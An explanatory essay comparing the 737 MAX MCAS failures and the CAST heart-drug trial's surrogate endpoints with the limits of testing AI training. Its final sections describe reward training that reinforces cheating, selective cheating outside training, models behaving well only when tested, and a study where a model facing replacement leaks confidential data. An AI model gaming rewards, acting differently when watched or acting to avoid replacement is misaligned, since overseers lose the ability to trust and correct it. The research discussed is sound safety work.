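Few people outside Boeing could challenge these assumptions. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, which it oversaw with an office of 45. It at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis, because nobody had used the stabilizer to change the feel of the control column before.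 The panel thought this analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

The rules for updating an existing aircraft also drew attention away from the sensors. Boeing had to examine each change and the parts it affected. The sensors fell outside this review because they were the same as on the NG and MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS relied on their readings. A false reading, which had set off misleading alarms on older 737s, could now cause MCAS to move the tail, so the sensors' long service record was a poor guide to their safety on the MAX.

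### One bad sensor, two crews

In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and nobody noticed.

On the next flight, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and never stopped. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct them. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. After this had happened several times, the captain turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. He turned it back on, the problem returned, and he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

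This near miss showed both the danger and a way to survive it, but the next crew did not get a full account. The captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light to an engineer. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) lists poor documentation of the earlier problems among the lapses Indonesian investigators identified.

On 29 October the same aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610. The stick shaker started again, and the instruments disagreed so much that the first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but because of an error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

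When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times. The pilots countered all but the last few movements, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

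Boeing's manual could not have helped the pilots understand what was happening, because Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft in early 2016, around the time it extended the system. As a result, the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS either.

### From the first crash to the second

In early November, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a faulty angle sensor could make the aircraft push its nose down, and referred pilots to an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer. In an emergency directive, the FAA made the checklist mandatory in these circumstances and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA also told Boeing to change the software.

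In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House committee made the estimate public a year later. It works out to roughly one crash every two or three years, or about a 10 per cent chance of a crash in any three months. The chance should have been lower at first, because airlines had received only a small part of the expected fleet, but the second crash came about three months after the estimate. This might have been bad luck, but the analysts had also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. When they made the estimate, two crews had faced the fault and one had crashed.

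The FAA had some reason to let the MAX keep flying. Investigators had quickly found the faulty sensor, Boeing was working on a repair, and the first Lion Air crew had saved the aircraft with the switches that the directive prescribed. But the directive would work only if pilots reliably did what the second crew had failed to do.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives an example of how unreliable such instructions can be. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin-altitude horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later on board a 737 when the horn went off, and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually added a briefing before the first flight of each day. Members of the panel proposed that after a fatal crash, the FAA should consider tolerating only 10 to 25 per cent of the risk it normally accepts while a repair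 is under way.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, but MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew then turned off the stabilizer motor, as the directive required.

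But the stabilizer was still tilted too far nose-down, and with the motor off the crew could move it only by turning a wheel in the cockpit. Turning the wheel takes more force the further the stabilizer is out of position and the faster the aircraft is flying. The directive had mentioned using the electric switches to relieve the load before turning the motor off, but only as an option. About half a minute before impact, the crew seem to have turned the motor back on. They briefly moved the stabilizer in the right direction, but five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

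Other countries began grounding the MAX within a day or two. The FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. The grounding lasted 20 months, the longest for a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*).

### The redesign

The FAA listed seven faults and the change that addressed each:

| Fault | Change |
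|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The software compares both sensors and does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS acted again after each correction by the pilots | MCAS acts once, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Repeated movements could add up | A limit on the stabilizer's position leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |
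| Safety depended on a quick response from the pilots | The three software changes above, eight new or revised procedures, and extra training |
| The sensor-disagreement message did not work on every aircraft | The message is standard |
| A very rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The two flight computers check each other and stop false commands |
| A repair shop could miscalibrate a sensor without noticing | Repair shops make an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors before flying the MAX again |

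Boeing had begun with a narrower repair, which mainly changed when MCAS started and reset. The computer fault had not caused either crash, and Boeing and the FAA found it only because they went on to examine everything that could move the stabilizer. The search also showed that some of the stabilizer's wires ran so close together that damage to a single bundle could have moved the stabilizer, so Boeing separated them.

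The FAA had the redesign checked by a board of experts who had not worked on the original approval, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own review, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS were "not an isolated case". When EASA's pilots simulated various failures, some results differed from Boeing's documents. EASA found no other reason to keep the aircraft grounded, but it banned one type of precision approach and had Boeing agree to improve its safety assessments. Boeing also agreed to make the angle-of-attack system more reliable on the next version, the 737-10, and then on MAX aircraft already in service. In NASA's terms, the software repaired a proximate cause, and the changes to Boeing's methods came closer to addressing the root cause.

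### Who or what was to blame

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design, the maintenance and the crew's performance. Ethiopia's final report on the second crash, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but objected that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and that the Ethiopian investigators had not adequately examined the crew's performance. The Ethiopian investigators suspected that the sensor failed because of an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought something had hit the vane, most likely a bird.

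The NTSB's criticism of the crew is compatible with its earlier criticism of Boeing. In 2019 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. A better response might have saved both aircraft, but it was still a mistake to approve a design that needed one. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond quickly, whether on the MAX or other airliners, consider every alarm that the same failure would set off.

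There is also disagreement about whether Boeing broke the rules. A document on the US Senate commerce committee's website, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, treats the design faults as breaches of existing regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned several points of compliance but found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for updating an older aircraft. It put more weight on the limits of the rules, which cannot cover every interaction in a complex system. Stricter enforcement might have prevented the crashes if Boeing broke the rules, but if it mostly followed them, regulators also need to judge whether a compliant design is safe.

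### Did the software hide a fault in the airframe?

MCAS arguably suppressed a symptom. The position of the engines made the nose tend to rise near a stall, and Boeing left them there and used software to change what the pilot felt. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610* points out that an electronic imitation of aerodynamic behaviour can malfunction in ways that the shape of a wing cannot.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem like the NG. The House committee reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. According to the committee, Boeing staff had noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more training and make approval harder. Boeing justified keeping some older features partly by assuming that MAX pilots would already know the NG, but the first officer of the Ethiopian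 flight had gone straight to the MAX.

Defenders of the basic idea reply that artificial control feel is normal engineering. The 737 NG already had software that moved the stabilizer to give pilots the right feel as their speed changed, and MCAS extended it. On this view, Boeing's mistakes were to rely on a single sensor and to expect too much of pilots.

Flight tests strongly support this view. EASA flew the MAX without MCAS and found that it remained stable and could continue safely to a landing, although it needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control. The evidence on the stall itself is less consistent. The FAA reported that the basic stall characteristics met the rules with or without MCAS, which is hard to reconcile with EASA's finding. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which finished its work before either regulator did, could not rule out that MCAS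 was in effect a stall-protection system. If it was, its design would not have met the FAA's own guidance, because one failed sensor could trigger it.

On balance, MCAS is a poor example of symptom suppression, although its original version was far more dangerous than the handling problem it solved. The rule concerns how hard pilots have to pull, and when MCAS worked, they did have to pull harder. The engines still pushed the nose up, but the tests suggest that the aircraft was safe without MCAS, in which case this was not a hidden danger.

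Removing MCAS from the manual is a better example of hiding a symptom. An important difference between two aircraft normally shows up in the manuals and in the training that regulators require. Boeing removed that sign of the difference without removing the difference itself.

The redesign depends on the aircraft being safe without MCAS, which Boeing added to correct controls that felt too light. If the two sensors disagree, the new software disables MCAS, and the pilots have to land with the controls uncorrected.

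## Drugs that improved the measurement while patients died

It is debatable whether the 737 MAX's software hid a fault. Medicine has clearer cases because researchers can randomly assign treatments and count the deaths. In the best-known case, drugs that removed a warning sign from heart patients' monitors more than doubled their risk of dying.

### Why doctors treated extra heartbeats

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Afterwards the heart may make extra beats, contracting before it has filled with blood. Many patients don't feel them, but a portable monitor records them. According to the standard explanation, quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996)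 reports that patients with these irregular rhythms were almost four times as likely to die of cardiac complications.

Doctors also had drugs that made the extra beats go away. The FDA had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed the drugs to people without symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' 1989 estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. Maloney added that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' ability to cause dangerous rhythms. Nobody had yet tested whether patients who took them lived longer.

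### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs, which at that stage included a third, moricizine. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. By March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had done so, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). The trial then randomly assigned each of them to take either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

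This design favoured the drugs, because it left out everyone whose extra beats they had failed to suppress. If removing extra beats saved lives, CAST should have shown it. Instead, in April 1989 the board monitoring the trial's safety found so many deaths among patients on encainide and flecainide that the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final totals, after a mean of ten months:

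| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Deaths per hundred patients | 8.3 | 3.5 |

Patients on the drugs were therefore 2.4 times as likely to die (8.3 ÷ 3.5). The drugs caused about 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients, or one for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators could not say how the drugs had caused them.

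If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have killed nearly 10,000 of them in ten months. Many took the drugs for other conditions, so nobody knows the real number. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a claim that flecainide alone killed over 50,000 people. That looks too high, since at CAST's rates both drugs together would have taken more than four years to kill that many.

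The early results showed no clear harm from moricizine, so the investigators continued with it alone in a second trial, CAST-II. They looked for patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks. They also gave some patients a placebo from the start. In the first trial everyone had taken a drug during the initial phase, so the investigators had no placebo group for comparison and couldn't tell whether the drugs were killing people in those first weeks.

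The investigators also stopped CAST-II early, because too many patients on moricizine were dying in the first two weeks and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In the longer phase, irregular rhythms caused death or cardiac arrest in 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II*, 2010). That difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that moricizine was harmful comes from the first two weeks.

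CAST showed that these drugs were deadly for these patients, but it did not show that extra beats are harmless. The beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, or they may be dangerous themselves, but less so than the drugs. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, helped such patients live longer, though apparently not by suppressing extra beats, according to Maloney. CAST is also weak evidence about other patients. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied the result to several heart conditions that the trial did not study.

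Philosophers of medicine often use this case to argue that doctors should trust statistics over explanations of how the body works. The philosopher Holman objects that drug companies' financial interests distorted the case too much for it to settle whether they should. Another weakness in the argument is that the fourfold difference in risk was also a statistic, and it misled doctors as much as the explanation did.

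### Why only randomisation revealed the harm

Treated patients seemed to be doing better, because the monitor showed fewer extra beats and most of them survived. When one died, the death looked like the kind doctors already feared after a heart attack. A doctor with 20 such patients could expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. The doctor could not reliably notice one extra death among 20 patients, or know that a drug had caused it.

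Watching for side effects would not have helped much either. Patients on the drugs died more often than patients on placebo, but the two groups were about equally likely to faint, develop heart failure, need a pacemaker or have a dangerous rhythm that they survived.

Comparing patients whose extra beats went away with patients whose extra beats persisted would have been even worse. Across the two trials, extra beats were easy to suppress in 1,778 patients and hard to suppress in 1,173. The patients with easily suppressed beats had 41 per cent fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms, and the gap was still 34 per cent after the investigators allowed for other differences, such as age and heart function. The drugs probably worked best on the hearts that were in least danger anyway, but a doctor looking at these figures could have concluded that suppression saved lives. Randomisation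 avoids this mistake. Everyone in the main trial had extra beats that a drug could suppress, and chance alone decided who took the drug and who took the placebo.

### Other treatments that improved the wrong thing

Doctors had used the count of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint for survival. Fleming and DeMets collected many other cases in which a surrogate improved and patients did not:

| Treatment | What improved | What happened to patients |
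|---|---|---|
| Sodium fluoride for brittle bones (202 women, four years) | Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35 per cent | 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 on placebo |
| Quinidine for an irregular heart rhythm (six trials combined) | 50 per cent still had a normal rhythm after a year, against 25 per cent without it | 2.9 per cent died, against 0.8 per cent |
| Milrinone for heart failure | Hearts pumped more blood and patients could exercise more | 29 per cent died, against 23 per cent on placebo |
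| Zidovudine for HIV before symptoms appeared (1,749 people, three years) | Patients kept more CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys | 95 died, against 76 of those who waited for symptoms |

Fluoride added bone, but the researchers who ran the trial concluded that it also made the bone brittle. The evidence of harm is weaker for zidovudine, and the safer conclusion is that starting it early did no good. More patients died in the group that started early than in the group that started later (95 and 76), but the difference could be chance, and the number who died or developed AIDS or a related condition was similar in both groups (175 and 171).

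These examples can't show how often surrogates fail, because Fleming and DeMets were looking for failures. Their figures on 16 major HIV trials give a better indication. Treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight trials, and CD4 counts improved in seven of those. In the other eight it did not, but CD4 counts still improved in six. An improved count therefore correctly predicted a benefit in 7 of 13 trials, hardly better than chance.

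A surrogate can also hide a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their white blood cells cannot kill microbes properly. Researchers hoped that interferon gamma would restore this ability, and at first planned a short trial measuring only how well the cells worked. Before starting, they changed the plan and counted infections instead. The drug cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill microbes, so the original trial would have led them to reject a good treatment.

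### Measurements that worked

Blood pressure is the best-known example of a surrogate measure that worked. In one early trial, a treatment programme that began with diuretics cut deaths by 17 per cent among people with mildly raised blood pressure. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets still warned that blood pressure might be misleading for newer drugs, some of which might increase the risk of heart attacks. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) cites blood pressure as a validated surrogate for trials of drugs that lower it.

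HIV researchers also did better when they measured the virus itself. In 1996 the newest drugs greatly reduced the amount of virus in the blood (the viral load), but only briefly, and Fleming and DeMets warned that this drop could make the drugs look better than they were. Drug combinations later kept the virus down for years, deaths fell sharply, and viral load became a standard basis for approving HIV drugs.

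Cholesterol has been a good surrogate for some treatments and a bad one for others, so doctors could not tell from cholesterol alone whether a treatment saved lives. In 50 trials of older treatments, including special diets and hormones, cholesterol fell by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. Then, in a large Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent.

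### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the standard definition. A measurement is a valid surrogate if a test of whether treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently. In practice, the measurement must carry information about the outcome, and it must capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. The second requirement is known as Prentice's criterion:

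P(outcome | measurement, treatment) = P(outcome | measurement)

Under Prentice's criterion, once we know a patient's measurements, learning which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk. Extra heartbeats were very informative about the risk of death, but they failed this criterion badly. Patients whose extra beats had gone away on encainide or flecainide should have been at least as safe as patients on placebo, but they died 2.4 times as often.

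The formula includes the treatment, so no measurement is valid for every treatment. In Prentice's example, researchers testing classes that teach people not to smoke might reasonably use smoking as a surrogate for lung cancer. Smoking would be useless as a surrogate in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer, because the pill might work, or do harm, without changing how much people smoke.

If a measurement meets the criterion, a treatment that leaves the measurement unchanged also leaves the outcome unchanged. But *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that an effect on the measurement does not prove an effect on the outcome.

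Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

- The measurement is a by-product of the disease and plays no part in causing the harm, just as an oil warning light plays no part in wrecking the engine.
- The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that the measurement reflects.
- The treatment works in a way that the measurement misses, as interferon gamma did.
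- The treatment does something else to the body, as fluoride did when it made bones brittle.

They think unintended effects like fluoride's are usually the most likely explanation, and the hardest to guard against because nobody knows to look for them. They also admit their explanations of particular failures are speculative.

### The surrogate paradox

Yin and colleagues explain why a treatment can harm patients on average even though it improves a measurement and improving that measurement helps patients on average. This is called the surrogate paradox, and it can occur even when the measurement causes the outcome and the treatment acts only through it.

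They illustrate the paradox with an invented example about a heart drug, taken from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are fragile. 98 per cent of these survive if their extra heartbeats stop, and none survive otherwise. The other 700 are sturdy, and 98 or 99 per cent of them survive whether or not the beats stop.

| | Fragile patients (300) | Sturdy patients (700) | All patients (1,000) |
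|---|---|---|---|
| No extra beats, without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| No extra beats, with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients without extra beats, but 49 more patients die. It suppresses extra beats in patients who hardly needed it, and causes fatal ones in some others. If doctors cannot tell fragile patients from sturdy ones, they will see only the improvement on the monitors.

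Yin and colleagues also worked out a check that does not require knowing who is fragile. The benefit of improving the measurement has to exceed a threshold, which researchers can calculate from the records of untreated patients and the measurements in the new trial. In this example, stopping everyone's extra beats would raise survival by 30 percentage points compared with stopping nobody's. The threshold is 37 points, so researchers using the check would have seen that they should not rely on the monitor. However, they would first need an estimate of the 30-point benefit, and for most measurements nobody has a good estimate.

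*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox: patients with better measurements have better outcomes, the treatment improves measurements across their whole range, and treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same measurement. But checking the last condition requires following treated patients until the outcome is known, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary.

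A valid surrogate therefore differs from a misleading one mainly in its track record. DeMets and colleagues want researchers to understand how the disease and the treatment work, and also to check across many completed trials whether treatments that improved the measurement more also helped patients more. In 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, the correlation between effects on tumour shrinkage and effects on survival was only 0.57. DeMets and colleagues also warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another.

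Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so a trial gives the average for each group but doesn't show whether the patients whose measurements improved were the ones who benefited. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, therefore score a surrogate on the worst case that fits the data. If the data can't rule out that a better measurement goes with a worse outcome, the score shrinks towards zero. They also adjust for differences between the patients in a trial and the patients whom doctors want to treat. Their example is an easy test, because it uses the change in kidney function over 18 months to predict the change over two years.

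### How often drugs approved on surrogates turn out to help

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Most of the recent research on this "accelerated approval" is about cancer drugs, for which the surrogate is often tumour shrinkage.

Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) summarises a study of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 19 of the treatments had failed to improve survival or quality of life in their confirmatory trials, and 7 still had no results. The other 20, or 43 per cent, had a demonstrated benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22 per cent, or about ten of the 46, were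 no longer on the market for the approved use. The FDA also moved many drugs to regular approval, but in 29 of 48 cases it again relied on surrogate measures.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers a longer period, 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed a significant improvement in survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

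Despite these figures, many of the other drugs may still be useful, because a trial can miss a real benefit if it enrolls too few patients or if patients in the control group later switch to the new drug. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes that some drugs approved this way, such as pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma, have transformed cancer treatment. Requiring survival data from the start would have delayed them for patients who had little time left. But the system depends on companies finishing the confirmatory trials, and nearly half of the uses approved between 1992 and 2020 had no completed trial, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

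### What carries over to machines

Prentice's criterion applies outside medicine too, whenever people judge a change by a measurement instead of by the outcome they care about. AI developers do this when they use tests as stand-ins for safe behaviour. A test that predicted behaviour well before a change may stop predicting it afterwards, and a test that was reliable for one training method may need checking again for another. But there is no reason to expect a computer program to react to training as a heart reacts to encainide, and the failure rates of cancer drugs can't be used to estimate how often repairs to AI systems fail.

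AI developers have a large advantage over doctors, who can't copy a patient before treatment. Developers can keep a copy of a model from before a change and give both versions the same tasks, which makes it much easier to see what the change did on those tasks.

AI developers are at a disadvantage because they often lack an outcome they can count. CAST's investigators could count deaths, and about one treated patient in 12 died, which was enough to reveal the harm within months. Developers cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a safety test was valid, and a much rarer harm would not show up in a trial of CAST's size.

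The heart monitors in CAST were also accurate. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, and would have done so whether or not anyone was recording them. But an AI model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, in which case even the measurement of its behavior would be wrong.

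## What a training update changes inside a model

AI developers can see much more of what they have changed than CAST's investigators could. They can compare every parameter in a model before and after a training update, and they know the formula that produced each change, but they find it hard to tell what the changes mean.

### The update rule

When developers train a model on sample answers, each update follows one rule:

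new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all the model's parameters, often billions of numbers. L is the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The gradient, ∇L, has one entry for each parameter, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The step size, η, is a small number that developers choose. If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2, and the step size is 0.01, then its new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. A parameter that made no difference to the loss has an entry of zero, so it does not change.

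For a language model, the loss on one sample answer is usually

L = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's t-th token (a word or fragment of a word), y_<t is everything before that token, and π_θ is the probability the model gives it. The Σ adds up the results for all the tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11.

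Training by reward uses answers that the model produced itself. In its simplest form the rule is

θ_new = θ_old + η A ∇log π_θ(y | x)

where y is the model's answer and A is its reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same task. The sign is now plus because developers want more reward, whereas they wanted less loss. Suppose a model attempts a hard task four times. Three honest attempts fail and earn 0, and one cheat passes and earns 1. The average is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the cheat and −0.25 for each honest attempt. The update makes the cheat more likely and the honest attempts less likely. If the developers catch the cheat and score it −1, the signs reverse.

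In the repair of the 737's rudder, investigators located a suspect valve and explained how it could fail, and Boeing specified a new design that engineers could test against that explanation. Nobody does any of this in a training update. The procedure adjusts every parameter that affected the loss, the reward marks an answer as bad without indicating why, and the arithmetic determines the change.

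Only the last step has a close equivalent in AI training. After a repair, programmers run regression tests to check that the old failure is gone and that everything else still works. AI developers can also rerun a failed task, but their tests cover only the tasks they think to include.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 coding tasks, none of which involves a database. A checker catches every cheat. An honest solution has a loss of 0 and a cheat has a loss of 1. Compare two policies the model might learn:

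| Policy | Behaviour on the 1,000 training tasks | Average training loss | Behaviour on a database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheat | Honest | 0 | Honest |
| Cheat only in situations absent from training | Honest | 0 | Cheats |

Both policies have the same loss because they produce the same answers on every training task. That loss is as low as it can go, so the gradient is zero and further training would leave either model unchanged. A held-out test would distinguish them only if it included a database task. If the developer adds one such task to the training, the selective cheat's average loss rises to 1/1,001, and updates start to move the model away from that policy. But a model that cheats only in situations still absent from training would fit the larger set perfectly.

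A model can follow the selective policy without being cunning. If it has learned only to avoid the tricks that training penalised, it may use a different one when a new kind of task allows it.

The AI researcher Sam Marks gave a similar example in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In his example, users press a thumbs-up button during training exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value happy users or pressed buttons, and it would earn the same reward either way. Marks thought it was not obvious which the model would learn to value.

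What a model learns in such cases depends on where its parameters started, how easy each policy is to learn, and how varied the training data are. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) demonstrated all three effects in a harmless version of the problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to count the letter b. In some experiments every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting b's or by counting a's and adding one.

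Models with little earlier training in counting b's (0.1 per cent of examples) used the shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. Models with more of this training learned to count b's properly, as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Models without it needed both pattern-breaking strings and a larger step size to learn to count properly.

Training is probably less likely to produce the selective cheat, which is harder to learn because the model has to tell new situations from old ones as well as solve the task. This is less reassuring in Marks's example, because "pressed" may be as simple a concept as "happy" for a model that knows about the button.

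### What the model read first

Developers can deliberately shape the model that fine-tuning starts from. Some AI companies write a model spec, a document describing how their model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing such a spec. They did this after the models had learned to predict text but before fine-tuning them on sample conversations.

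Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. The other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

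The method also helped in a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. Training on the documents and then on ordinary conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither step alone reduced the rate nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough sample conversations that included written-out reasoning.

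Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how long the effect of such documents lasts. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter for sharing out work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who always chose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after training on the cheapest-crew documents.

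Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher acted on the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, the charter model trained with the conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one trained without them, so anyone who checked the repair by asking the model about its values would have missed the change.

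The documents also helped less with rules that the examples never demonstrated. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 per cent. In another model, they raised compliance with the charter by 34 percentage points when training used sample answers, but by only 8 when it used rewards without written-out reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple fictional setting, and AI companies may have better methods.

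These results are encouraging for a developer who knows which situations separate the right motive from the wrong one, because a couple of hundred examples can determine which motive the model learns. They are discouraging for a developer who doesn't know and may have a few wrongly scored tasks in the training data.

### The case that gradients reach the cause

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think this way of training is a strong reason for optimism. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Belrose had made the central argument earlier that year in *AI pause will likely backfire*.

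Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment. They cannot see which connections between neurons produced a lie, let alone adjust them. AI developers, by contrast, have "full read-write access" to a neural network. For any behaviour they can score, they can calculate how each parameter contributed and adjust every parameter to improve the score. An update therefore alters the computations that produced the output. On this view, a training update makes a deeper change than a beating does, which answers Alexander's story about the demons.

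Belrose argues that this makes gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small updates, "almost impossible to trick". If an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, the planning would take up parts of the network that could otherwise improve its score, so updates would almost surely turn those parts to other work. The procedure also tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret plot is an unnecessary complication. Belrose adds that the brain's reward system also changes neural circuits directly, using fairly crude signals, and reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts.

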